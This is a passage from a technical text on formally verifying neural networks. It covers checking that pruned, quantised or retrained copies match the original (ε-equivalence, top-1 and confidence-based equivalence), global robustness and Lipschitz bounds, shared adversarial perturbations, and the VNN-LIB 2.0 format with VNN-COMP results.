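Differential verification must pair every unit in one network with a unit in the other. If a layer has fewer units in one network, we can add units whose weights are all zero, which is also how the method handles pruning. A difference in the number of layers is harder to handle, and VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same depth. We could pad the shallower network with layers that pass their input on unchanged, but the paired units would then compute unrelated quantities and their differences would be large.

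Even when two networks have identical architectures, their weights may be too far apart for ReluDiff to prove equivalence. Teuber and colleagues tested this in 2021 on ACAS Xu networks. Rounding to 16 bits changed the weights by about 0.00009 on average, and ReluDiff proved equivalence quickly. Retraining changed them by about 0.48. On the retrained copies, ReluDiff was much slower than NNEquiv and could not establish equivalence at ε = 0.05, whereas NNEquiv took three to five and a half minutes. On the rounded copies, ReluDiff was faster than NNEquiv because of the slivers described above. The two approaches are therefore complementary, at least among tools of that date.

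A network's weights can change without changing its function. If we swap the two units of the example network, together with their outgoing weights, its output stays the same. But a differential verifier would now pair x + 0.5 with 2x − 0.5. The difference in each pair can be as large as 2, and the outgoing weights also differ by 2. With plain intervals and the last row of the case table, the bound on the output difference is 7, although the true difference is zero. Comparing the two exact output ranges would give a bound of 0.75. Rounding and pruning keep the units in order, so they don't cause this problem. A network distilled from a new random start has no such order, so a verifier would first have to find a good matching between the units, if one exists.

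Teuber and colleagues likewise report that the speed-ups may shrink as the two networks' weights diverge and as relaxation errors accumulate over the layers. For networks with very different weights, the remaining options are enumeration, a MILP or an ordinary verifier applied to the joined network. These treat the two networks as one network of twice the size.

### Reusing a proof for the copy

A bound on the difference can transfer a safety proof from the original network f₁ to its copy f₂. Suppose we have proved that aᵀf₁(x) ≤ b − m, where m is a safety margin, and that no output differs by more than ε between the networks. Then aᵀf₂(x) exceeds aᵀf₁(x) by at most ε‖a‖₁, so the copy satisfies aᵀf₂(x) ≤ b if ε‖a‖₁ ≤ m. The same bound can be reused for many properties, which helps if verifying each one again on the copy would take a lot of computation.

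The sign of the difference can matter. The original f stays below the limit of 0.8 with a margin of 0.05, but f′ differs from it by up to 0.5, so the rule above can't show that f′ stays below the limit. However, differential verification showed that f′ − f lies in [−0.5, 0], so f′ never exceeds f and therefore f′ ≤ 0.75.

If the transfer fails, we can still reuse the old proof's splits. The proof that f ≤ 0.8 divided [−1, 1] into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. We can start with the same parts for f′ and compute new bounds, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The zonotope's bound for f′ on the undivided interval is 1, so the old splits save some searching. This is sound because the verifier takes only the splits from the old proof and recomputes every bound with the copy's own weights.

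### Copies with a different activation

Some copies replace the ReLU itself. Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on data that it cannot read, but common schemes support only addition and multiplication, so engineers substitute a polynomial p for each ReLU. Differential verification extends naturally to this case, because

p(s′) − ReLU(s) = [p(s′) − ReLU(s′)] + [ReLU(s′) − ReLU(s)].

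The first bracket is the polynomial's own error, which we can bound over the range of s′, and the case table covers the second. For inputs between −R and R, the best quadratic polynomial is

p(s) = s/2 + s²/(2R) + R/16,

and its error is at most R/16. The inputs to the example network's two units lie within 1.5 and 2.5 of zero. With a polynomial fitted to each range, the errors are at most 0.09375 and 0.15625, so the encrypted copy differs from f by at most 0.25.

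The range matters more here than for a ReLU because the quadratic term dominates outside it. The polynomial fitted to R = 1.5 returns about 4.6 at s = 3 and 25 at s = 8. In a deep network, a small excess in one layer can push the next layer's inputs out of range, where the error grows quickly. A verifier must therefore bound the copy's actual inputs at every layer rather than assume that the designer's ranges still hold.

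### Estimates from random inputs

For networks too large for any of these methods, one can test the difference on random inputs and give a statistical guarantee, like the one described for test images in the noise buffer problem. This works for networks of any size or architecture, but the guarantee is weaker than ε-equivalence because it limits how often the copy differs from the original, but not by how much. For example, three extra ReLUs can add a spike of any height to a copy of the example network. If the spike covers one ten-thousandth of the interval, 10,000 uniform samples will all miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

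## Checking that two classifiers make the same decisions

Many systems act only on a network's decision, such as which class has the highest score, and ignore the exact scores. Comparing two networks for such a system means checking whether they make the same decision, which is slightly different from bounding the difference between their outputs. In the published VeryDiff paper, Teuber and colleagues argue that numerical bounds alone cannot guarantee that two networks reach the same decision.

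### Close outputs and equal decisions

Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever the example network's output is above 0.3, which happens for x between −0.2 and 0.7. The output of the copy without the second unit's bias, f′(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(2x), is above 0.3 only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. The two classifiers therefore disagree for every x from 0.2 up to 0.7, a quarter of the input range.

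A much closer copy can also disagree with the original. The function f(x) − 0.01 differs from f by 0.01 everywhere, but only the original raises the alarm when x is between −0.2 and −0.19 or between 0.69 and 0.7. A smaller error narrows these intervals but does not remove them.

Conversely, two classifiers can make the same decisions even when their outputs are far apart. For example, if one classifier's scores are always double the other's, both give the same class the highest score.

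### Top-1 equivalence

Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on X if they choose the same class for every x in X. Formally, whenever class k has the highest score in the original, possibly tied with others, it must also have the highest score in the copy. Let y = f₁(x) be the original's scores and y′ = f₂(x) the copy's. For each ordered pair of different classes k and j, we solve

maximise y′ⱼ − y′ₖ subject to x in X and yₖ ≥ yᵢ for every other class i.

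For each ordered pair of different classes k and j, the constraints restrict the inputs to those that the original network assigns to class k, and the objective maximises the lead of class j over k in the copy. The networks are top-1 equivalent exactly when none of these maxima is above zero. Ten classes give 90 such problems.

The alarm is a two-class classifier with the score f(x) for "alarm" and the constant 0.3 for "no alarm". Where the original raises the alarm, the largest value of 0.3 − f′(x) is 0.5, at x = 0.7, so the copy misses some alarms. Where the original doesn't, the largest value of f′(x) − 0.3 is 0, so the copy never raises a false alarm. Solving for each pair of classes separately also shows which kinds of mistake the copy can introduce.

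A copy that gave every class the same score would pass this test, because every class would tie for the highest score. If a maximum is exactly zero, the copy's choice may depend on its rule for breaking ties.

As with ε-equivalence, a MILP can solve each problem exactly. VeryDiff instead encloses the networks' outputs in zonotopes, which turns each problem into a linear program. If the maximum is positive, VeryDiff checks whether the solution is a real disagreement and splits the input set if it isn't.

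### Why the exact problem is hard

Teuber and colleagues proved that top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, like ε-equivalence. The activation patterns of both networks again serve as a short certificate, and checking it takes one linear program for each pair of classes.

To show hardness, they adapt the construction for ε-equivalence, which starts from the question of whether any input of a single network satisfies a list of linear inequalities on the network's input and output. This time the inequalities are strict, so v(x), the largest amount by which x breaks any of them, is negative exactly when x satisfies them all. In a slightly simplified form of the construction, the first classifier always returns the scores 1 and −1, so it chooses class 1. The second returns v(x) and −v(x), so it prefers class 2 exactly when v(x) < 0. The two classifiers therefore disagree on exactly the inputs that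 satisfy all the inequalities.

The inequalities must be strict because the second classifier only ties when v(x) = 0, and a tie doesn't count as a disagreement. Earlier hardness proofs forced each input to be exactly 0 or 1, which strict inequalities cannot do. Teuber and colleagues therefore let each input be slightly off. For x in [0, 1], the gadget

η − x + ReLU(2x − 1)

is positive only if x is within η of 0 or 1. If the logical formula has n clauses and η is less than 1/(n + 3), these small errors can never add up to make an unsatisfied formula look satisfied.

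### Why large input sets usually fail

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs where its highest scores tie. The formal definition requires the copy to tie between the same classes wherever the original does, so the boundary cannot move at all within X. Pruning or retraining almost always moves it a little, so any input set that the boundary crosses is likely to contain a disagreement, even if the copy is excellent.

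Top-1 equivalence can still hold on small input sets. Teuber and colleagues tested two pruned digit classifiers on 1,199 problems, in which either every pixel could change by three to five grey levels or 15 to 21 chosen pixels could change freely. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 895 problems and found 74 counterexamples when it bounded the two networks separately. Tracking the difference between the networks, which had helped greatly with ε-equivalence, lowered these numbers to 885 and 53.

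This is because the constraint allows the original's lead to be as small as 0, which leaves no margin for any difference between the networks. Suppose we know that the change in a class's lead is never worse than −0.2. The copy's lead could then be as low as −0.2, so we can't conclude that it picks the same class. If the constraint required the original's lead to be at least 0.2, the same bound would be enough to prove this. Teuber and colleagues conclude that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, not just to zonotopes.

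### Restricting the claim to confident decisions

They therefore weaken the property so that it covers only inputs on which the original is confident. Most classifiers turn their scores into confidences with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σᵢ exp(yᵢ),

which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For a threshold δ of at least 0.5 and below 1, the copy is δ-top-1 equivalent if it chooses the same class as the original on every x in X where the original's confidence is at least δ. The copy itself doesn't have to be confident.

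Softmax is not piecewise linear, but a simple linear condition can replace it. If pₖ ≥ δ, then (1 − δ)exp(yₖ) is at least δ times the sum of the other exponentials, and so at least δ exp(yⱼ) for each rival j. Taking logarithms gives

yₖ − yⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

The required lead is 0 for a threshold of 50 per cent, about 2.2 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent. VeryDiff adds this lead to the constraints on the original network and otherwise solves the same linear programs.

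The linear condition is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also admits some inputs below the confidence threshold. For five classes and a threshold of 90 per cent, the confidence can be as low as 69 per cent. A proof that the classifiers agree is still valid, since it covers more inputs than necessary, but a counterexample may fall below the threshold.

The close copy f(x) − 0.01 passes when the check is restricted to inputs where the original's confidence is at least 50.3 per cent. The original's lead on these inputs is at least 0.012, so a change of 0.01 cannot reverse the decision. The check still covers more than 97 per cent of the input range. But if the threshold is too high, the check covers no inputs. The largest lead in this example is 0.45, a confidence of 61 per cent, so any copy would pass at a threshold of 90 per cent.

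### Particle jets and rice

The main test used classifiers for the Large Hadron Collider, whose first filter must discard most events in real time on custom hardware, so small networks are valuable. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks to sort particle jets into five classes from 16 measurements. They removed 10 to 50 per cent of each network's ReLUs and trained the results a little further, which gave 40 copies. They checked each copy on five input boxes, the smallest reaching 0.1 standard deviations from the mean and the largest 3, and at eight thresholds (0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 1 − 10⁻⁷). That made 1,600 checks, each limited to ten minutes.

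A second test used networks that classify rice as one of two varieties based on seven measured features. The table compares VeryDiff with and without a zonotope for the difference.

| Property and networks | Questions | Proved with the difference | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, digits, pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1, digits, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Confidence-based, particle jets | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
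| Confidence-based, rice, pruned | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| Confidence-based, rice, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

Tracking the difference now yields modestly more proofs and can be much faster, by up to 677 times on one group of jet questions with a threshold of 0.99. For one lightly pruned jet network, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a threshold of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without tracking the difference, it made four times as many splits but ran out of time after covering 19 per cent of the input box. The advantage shrinks for thresholds very close to 1.

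The 77 proofs cover only about 5 per cent of the jet questions. VeryDiff found real counterexamples to 1,427 others and left 96 undecided. There were so few proofs partly because many of the copies were poor. Of the 40 copies, 17 were less than 57 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for the originals, and a verifier should reject copies like these. But the result also shows that even the weakened property is hard to satisfy on large input sets.

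α,β-CROWN proved only 18 of the jet questions, covering ten of the copies. On questions that both tools proved, VeryDiff had a median speed-up of 325 times. The team ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor core, however, and it normally benefits greatly from a GPU, so this ratio probably overstates the advantage. For three of the ten copies, both tools succeeded only at a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁷, where the original must lead by about 16. Teuber and colleagues themselves call that an extremely limited guarantee.

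### What a difference bound transfers

A bound on the difference between the two networks' scores can also establish that they make the same decision, without any of these linear programs. If each of the copy's scores is within ε of the original's, the chosen class can lose at most ε and a rival can gain at most ε, so the lead falls by at most 2ε. The copy must therefore choose the same class whenever the original's lead is more than 2ε. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, because with ε = 0.1, scores of 1 and 0.8 could both become 0.9.

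Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, prove this bound and use it to verify a large network through a smaller, pruned copy. They compute lower and upper bounds on the pruned network's smallest margin over an input set. If the lower bound is above 2ε, the original is also robust, and if the upper bound is at or below −2ε, it is not. Otherwise, the method cannot decide. The bound they prove treats the two networks symmetrically, so someone who has verified the original can use it in the same way to verify the pruned copy before deploying it.

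The rule also connects the two kinds of equivalence. A confidence of at least δ guarantees a lead of ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which exceeds 2ε if

δ > 1/(1 + exp(−2ε)).

The ε-equivalence tests on pruned digit classifiers used ε = 1, which gives a confidence threshold of about 88.1 per cent. Each of VeryDiff's 352 proofs in these tests therefore also shows that the pruned copy makes the same decision as the original wherever the original is at least 89 per cent confident.

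Using ε alone can give a loose bound, because the errors in two scores often partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, if a copy adds 1 to every score, then ε = 1 but yₖ − yⱼ does not change. A verifier that tracks the difference between the two networks can bound the change in yₖ − yⱼ directly, as it would any other linear function of the outputs, and use that bound in place of 2ε.

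### Carrying a proof to a compressed controller

Suppose engineers compress the taxiing aircraft's network, whose estimates of sideways distance and heading error set the steering angle φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. They prove that, for every image in the verified set, the new estimates are within 0.1 metres and 0.5 degrees of the old ones. The steering angle then changes by at most

0.74 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.294 degrees.

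Any limit proven for one network's steering angle also holds for the other once it is loosened by 0.294 degrees. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway doesn't transfer as directly, because the difference between the networks can recur at every step and push the aircraft steadily to one side. But the engineers can widen each cell's range of steering angles by 0.294 degrees at both ends and recompute which cells the aircraft can reach, without analysing either network again.

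For a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, such as ACAS Xu, a proof about the whole encounter can transfer to a copy without any loss. It does so if the copy gives the same advice as the original in every state the system can reach, because both then produce the same sequence of states. Full equivalence is unlikely over so many states, but the 2ε rule can guarantee the same decision in most of them. On ACAS Xu networks, whose scores run from about −0.5 to 0.5, a difference of at most 0.05 preserves every decision with a lead above 0.1. Engineers then need to verify the copy itself only on the remaining states.

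Individual properties transfer in the same way. Property 3 requires at least one turn to have a lower score than "clear of conflict". If the best turn in the original network scores more than 0.1 below "clear of conflict" throughout the encounter, the copy satisfies the property too. Computing the optimum gives this margin, so an engineer who expects to compress a network later has a good reason to compute it.

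### The copy inherits the original's mistakes

If the reference network advises a dangerous turn, an equivalent copy does too. The confidence-based version has the same weakness, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Teuber and colleagues accept this on the grounds that engineers already trust the reference network, and they point to training methods that make confidences more accurate.

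When retraining corrects a fault, the retrained copy must disagree with the original on the affected inputs. A verifier reports these corrections as violations too, with the affected inputs as counterexamples, and it cannot determine which of the two networks is right.

Comparing accuracies also doesn't show whether two classifiers make the same decisions. Two jet classifiers that are each 75 per cent accurate could disagree on up to half of all events, if they never misclassified the same one. They could also agree on every event, including the quarter that both get wrong.

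## Comparing one network with itself on two inputs

Suppose that noise slightly changes every pixel a camera records, and we want to know how far a controller's output could move, whatever the original image was. This question involves two runs of the same network, and both inputs can vary. The general problem is

maximise h(f(x), f(x′)) subject to x and x′ in X and (x, x′) in R,

where h compares the two outputs and R contains the pairs of inputs that the claim covers, for example all pairs at most 0.1 apart.

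### Properties of several runs

Global robustness limits how far the output can move when the input changes by at most δ, for every starting point x in X rather than for one chosen input. The example network, f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 0.5), has slope 0, 1 or −1 on [−1, 1], so changing x by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1.

The local Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in X. It gives a global robustness bound of Lδ for every δ, but this bound can be loose when δ is large. The example network has L = 1, so the bound for δ = 1 is 1, although the network's output only ranges from 0 to 0.75.

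A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input never lowers the output. For instance, a braking controller shouldn't brake less when the car approaches an obstacle faster. To check this, we maximise f(x) − f(x′) over pairs in which x′ has a higher value of that input and is otherwise equal to x. The example network isn't monotone, because f(0.25) = 0.75 and f(1) = 0. This drop of 0.75 is the maximum.

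A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change d that an attacker adds to many inputs. Given k inputs, we ask how many of the network's decisions one d can spoil at once. A faulty camera that distorts every image in the same way poses the same problem.

### Why checking one run is not enough

A single-run property labels each pair of an input and its output as acceptable or not, so it cannot express monotonicity. Every constant function is monotone, so a property that accepted all monotone functions would have to accept every input with every output. It would then also accept the example network, which isn't monotone. The same argument works for global robustness and for limits on the Lipschitz constant, since constant functions satisfy those too.

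As when comparing two different networks, we can join two copies of the network into one larger network and use a single-run verifier, or encode both copies in one MILP, with the constraints in R linking their inputs. But k runs of a network with n unstable units need kn binary variables, so the number of activation patterns rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. Global robustness also covers all of X, so fewer units are stable than in a local robustness check.

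### Keeping the two runs linked

A relaxation of the joined network easily loses the connection between the two runs. The table shows what different methods prove about the example when x′ is within 0.1 of x.

| Method | Bound on the change in output |
|---|---|
| exact output range of each run, then compare | 0.75 |
| two copies, triangle relaxation in each | 1.15 |
| intervals for the difference between paired units | 0.3 |
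| linear bounds for the same differences | 0.2 |
| MILP with two copies | 0.1 |

The third and fourth rows use differential verification, but with identical networks and different inputs. Let Δ = x′ − x. The inputs to the two units then change by Δ and 2Δ, so their outputs change by at most 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 0.3 in total. The linear bounds show that the first unit's output rises by at most 0.5Δ + 0.05 and that the second unit's output changes by at least Δ − 0.1. Therefore

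f(x′) − f(x) ≤ 0.15 − 0.5Δ,

which is at most 0.2. To reach 0.2, the second unit would have to be active while the first was inactive, and no input does this.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) adds these differences to the two-copy MILP as variables. Each hidden unit has one variable for the difference between its inputs in the two copies and another for the difference between its outputs. The method relaxes the relation between these two variables with the same pair of lines that NeuroDiff uses. It then bounds the network a few layers at a time, keeping exact constraints for the units where the relaxation error could be largest.

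They first tested networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. With 32 hidden units, the exact MILP took 74 seconds and their method took 5. With 64 units, the MILP didn't finish within 24 hours, while their method took 50 seconds. Where the exact answer was known, their bound was 13 to 40 per cent above it. For a digit classifier with 5,824 hidden units, the method took 3.5 hours. Its bounds on two of the outputs were just under three times the largest changes an attack found.

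They also applied the method to a simulated car that uses a camera to follow another car. A network estimates the distance from the image, and a separate analysis shows that the car stays safe if the estimate is wrong by at most 0.14. Changing each pixel value by up to 2 of 255 levels provably changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's own error was at most 0.0730 on the data set, so the total is at most 0.1298, which is below the limit. This is a convincing use of a global bound, but 0.0730 was measured rather than proved, so a new image could produce a larger error. In simulations with changes of up to 10 levels, about 17 per cent of runs became unsafe.

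Such a bound also gives a simpler way to handle the noise buffer problem. If noise can never move the controller's output by more than ε, we can verify the generator and controller without noise and then loosen the resulting limit by ε. The loosened limit may be less tight than the one from solving the combined problem, but this approach avoids the nested search.

### Splitting on the difference

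When these bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on whether a unit's input is higher in the first run or the second, rather than on whether the unit is active. Their tool, SABRE, uses the dual of the linear program to estimate which split will help most. On 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, it solved more than methods that split individual units did.

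SABRE is incomplete, because knowing which run has the higher input doesn't make the ReLU linear. In the example network, splitting on the sign of Δ leaves the overall bound at 0.2, since the impossible combination of active and inactive units is still allowed when Δ is negative. Splitting on whether the first unit is active in each run, and then recomputing the ranges, gives the exact answer of 0.1. A verifier that could choose between the two kinds of split therefore seems worth trying.

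The standard file format for verification problems has been another obstacle. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge copies of a network into a single model. This stopped solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. The new version allows several networks in one problem and lets users state that two of them are equal.

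### Computing the Lipschitz constant from one input

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest size of the network's gradient over X. This removes the need to compare two inputs and to maximise a ratio, which a MILP can't express directly. If we measure input changes by the largest change to any entry, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

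A ReLU network has no gradient where a unit switches on or off. The proof therefore uses the generalised gradient, which is the set of limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. Automatic differentiation can return a value outside this set. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is equal to x, but software that sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at 0 returns a slope of 2 there instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis show that such errors can occur only when the units' switching points coincide in unusual ways, which happens for almost no choice of weights.

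Their method, LipMIP, encodes the calculation of the gradient alongside the network. Each unit's binary variable δ determines whether the gradient passes through that unit. In the example, the slope is

δ₁ − 2δ₂.

The constraints that link δ₁ and δ₂ to x allow slopes of 0, 1 and −1. They exclude δ₁ = 0 with δ₂ = 1, which would give a slope of −2, so L = 1. If we relax the binary variables, δ₁ = 0.5 with δ₂ = 1 becomes possible at x = 0.25, and the bound on L rises to 1.5.

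The same encoding can test monotonicity, because a ReLU network is monotone in an input exactly when its slope in that input is never negative. In the example, the smallest slope is −1, so the property fails, but only the two-run problem shows that the output can drop by as much as 0.75.

Jordan and Dimakis compared LipMIP with faster estimates on two networks. One has 60 hidden units and distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, and the other has 70 hidden units and uses synthetic data with ten inputs.

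| Method | Result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Time, synthetic | Error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest gradient at random inputs | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 39 s | 0 |
| LipMIP's linear relaxation | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| product of the layers' norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

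The relaxation did much worse on the synthetic data, perhaps because the input set was the whole unit cube rather than a small region around an image. Under a standard assumption, every polynomial-time algorithm makes large errors on some networks, because none can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

In one training experiment, penalising large weights led to a higher exact Lipschitz constant than using no penalty, although people often expect this penalty to make a network smoother. Rough estimates could have hidden the increase. Training on adversarial examples gave the lowest constant. The experiment used a small network and synthetic data, so the result may not hold more widely.

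In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) instead use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to compute an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant near a chosen input. They also give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The semidefinite programs become impractically large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the team first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near that input.

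### Why a classifier needs a confidence condition

If a classifier uses at least two classes on a connected set X, some change of size at most δ will alter its decision, however small δ > 0 is. As we move from an input in one class to an input in another, the decision must change somewhere, and near that point there are inputs in different classes as close together as we like. For example, the alarm that sounds when f(x) is above 0.3 is silent at x = −0.2 and sounds at x = −0.199.

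Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore restrict the claim to inputs where the chosen class leads every other by a minimum amount, much like the confidence condition for comparing two classifiers. They compute the smallest lead that is enough:

maximise the lead of class c at x, subject to the changed input x′ no longer belonging to class c.

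For the alarm and a change of at most 0.1, the answer is 0.1. At x = −0.1 the output is 0.4, and changing x to −0.2 silences the alarm. If the output is above 0.4, no change of at most 0.1 can silence it.

Their tool, VHAGaR, solves this problem as a MILP. It first runs an attack that searches for pairs of inputs with a large lead at x and a different decision at x′. It also looks for units whose behaviour in one run restricts their behaviour in the other. VHAGaR can handle changes other than pixel noise. In one test, a 3 × 3-pixel black square covered the centre of a digit, and VHAGaR found the exact lead above which a 2 could never become a 3. The verifier Marabou still had a gap of 86.6 between its bounds after three hours. Sampling suggested a lead only a third as large as the true one, which would have made the classifier look safer than it was. However, VHAGaR's search includes meaningless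 images, so real ones may need a smaller lead.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that even this condition is often too strict. It counts a change from a confident "dog" to a low-confidence "cat" as a failure, although a system might send low-confidence answers to a person anyway. Their symmetric version counts a failure only if the network is confident in both decisions. For the alarm, this reduces the required lead from 0.1 to 0.05, because two outputs on opposite sides of the threshold, each at least 0.05 from it, differ by at least 0.1. The symmetric version is suitable only if the system actually rejects answers below the confidence threshold.

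Their tool, TwoSafe, extends VeryDiff's zonotopes to two different inputs. If both inputs used the same variable, the analysis would cover only x = x′, and if they used separate variables, the inputs could lie anywhere in X. For the interval [−1, 1] and changes of up to 0.1, TwoSafe instead uses

x = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₂,
x′ = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The shared variable e₁ keeps the inputs close together, while e₂ and e₃ let them differ. These formulas produce every allowed pair and no others. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier verifiers for this kind of property handled about 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handles networks with 500 ReLUs and up to 561 inputs. These networks are still small, but some are useful in practice, such as one that recognises human activity from wearable sensors.

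A system can also check its lead while it runs. If a Lipschitz bound shows that a small change to the input can reduce the lead by at most D, such a change cannot alter any decision with a lead larger than D. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier programs for this check could wrongly certify an answer, and that an attacker could exploit the errors. Some of these programs used power iteration, which approaches a matrix's norm from below and so can underestimate D if it stops early. They wrote a replacement and formally verified its code.

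### One perturbation shared by many inputs

The alarm sounds at x₁ = −0.1 and at x₂ = 0.6, with an output of 0.4 at both. An attacker who can change the inputs by up to 0.15 can silence either alarm. But silencing the first takes a change d ≤ −0.1 and silencing the second takes d ≥ 0.1, so no single d silences both. Checking each input separately would not rule out both alarms failing.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, prove such results without encoding every ReLU k times. For each run i, linear bound propagation shows that the margin of the correct decision is at least pᵢᵀd + qᵢ. If one d spoiled every decision, all these bounds would be negative, and so would any weighted average of them. With weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and changes of at most ε per entry, the smallest possible average is

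Σᵢ λᵢqᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢpᵢⱼ|.

If this is positive, no shared perturbation makes every decision wrong. In the example, the margins are 0.1 + d and 0.1 − d. With equal weights, d cancels and the average is 0.1, so at least one alarm sounds.

Their tool, RACoon, uses gradient steps to improve the weights and the slopes of the linear bounds together. It then solves a small MILP, with binary variables only for the outputs, to find how many decisions can fail at once. The team compared it with an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues that links the runs only at their inputs. For a classifier of small colour photographs trained to be provably robust, RACoon raised the proven worst-case accuracy on ten images from 17 to 39 per cent on average. For one with standard training, the rise was only from 55 to 58 per cent. In a test on strings of 20 handwritten binary digits, the earlier method proved for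 one of the classifiers that a shared perturbation causes at most 11 wrong digits on average, and RACoon lowered this bound to 3. RACoon took less than 12 seconds on average in all these tests. It is incomplete, so the true worst case may be better than these figures.

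## Whether the computed optimum holds for the deployed network

All the bounds so far describe a function of real numbers, but an engineer deploys a program that reads the network's weights from a file and rounds the result of almost every operation. A proof can fail to cover that program if the query describes a different model, if rounding inside the verifier changes the verdict, or if rounding in the program changes the output.

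### Writing a query about several networks

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB forced users to merge networks before comparing them, so they verify a different file from the one they deploy, as Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) point out in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. A mistake in the merging, such as scaling the copy's input wrongly, could make the proof worthless without causing an error message.

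Users also had to build parts of the property into the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark takes the taxiing generator and controller of Katz and colleagues and compares the steering output with a linear function of the input. Version 1.0 could not express this comparison, so the benchmark's creators added connections that copy the inputs to the output and another layer that computes the linear function.

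Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) that December, makes merging unnecessary. After a line with the version number, this query checks whether the example network f and its copy f′, which lost the bias of its second unit, ever differ by more than 0.5:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
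  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== V[0] X[0]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.5)
            (> (- W[0] Y[0]) 0.5)))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample, so the verifier proves ε-equivalence by showing that no input satisfies them all. No input does so here, because the largest difference is exactly 0.5. Each network has its own input variable, and the second assertion makes the two inputs equal.

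The line `isomorphic-to f` means the two networks have the same graph of operations but may have different weights. A solver can then pair their units, as differential verification does. For two runs of one network, the user writes `equal-to f` instead, and both declarations must refer to the same model file. Roy and colleagues require isomorphic networks to have inputs and outputs of the same shape but let their number formats differ, which suits a quantised copy. A distilled network with fewer layers needs neither line. The format can also express the noise buffer problem, using a query that declares the generator and the controller and limits how far the controller's input may lie from the generator's output.

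Even in version 2.0, a query can refer only to the networks' own variables, but an engineer may want to state a limit in feet when the network receives a rescaled number. Daggitt and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that translates such specifications by solving for the engineer's variables in terms of the network's. In their tests, translation time grew linearly with the number of inputs.

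### How the 2026 tools handled several networks

Ladner and colleagues list two VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, isomorphic_acasxu_2026 and monotonic_acasxu_2026, each with 50 questions. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of them. Judging by the names, the first compares ACAS Xu networks that share a structure, and the second compares two runs of one network.

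Both sets were in the extended track, which had six benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. α,β-CROWN scored 600, so no tool beat it on either set. Vibecheck scored 574, so it earned at least 74 per cent of α,β-CROWN's points on each benchmark. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu sets in this track and scored 158 out of 200. So specialised tools such as VeryDiff are no longer the only ones that can handle multi-network questions. But these scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so they don't show how many of the 100 questions any tool solved.

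The main track has older benchmarks that combine several networks, or several runs of one network, into one model. In cGAN, a generator produces an image of an obstacle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. In dist_shift, a generator distorts a handwritten digit before a second network classifies it. LinearizeNN is the taxiing benchmark described above. Some nn4sys queries check whether networks for databases and video streaming are monotonic, which requires comparing a network's outputs on two inputs.

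| Benchmark | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| dist_shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |

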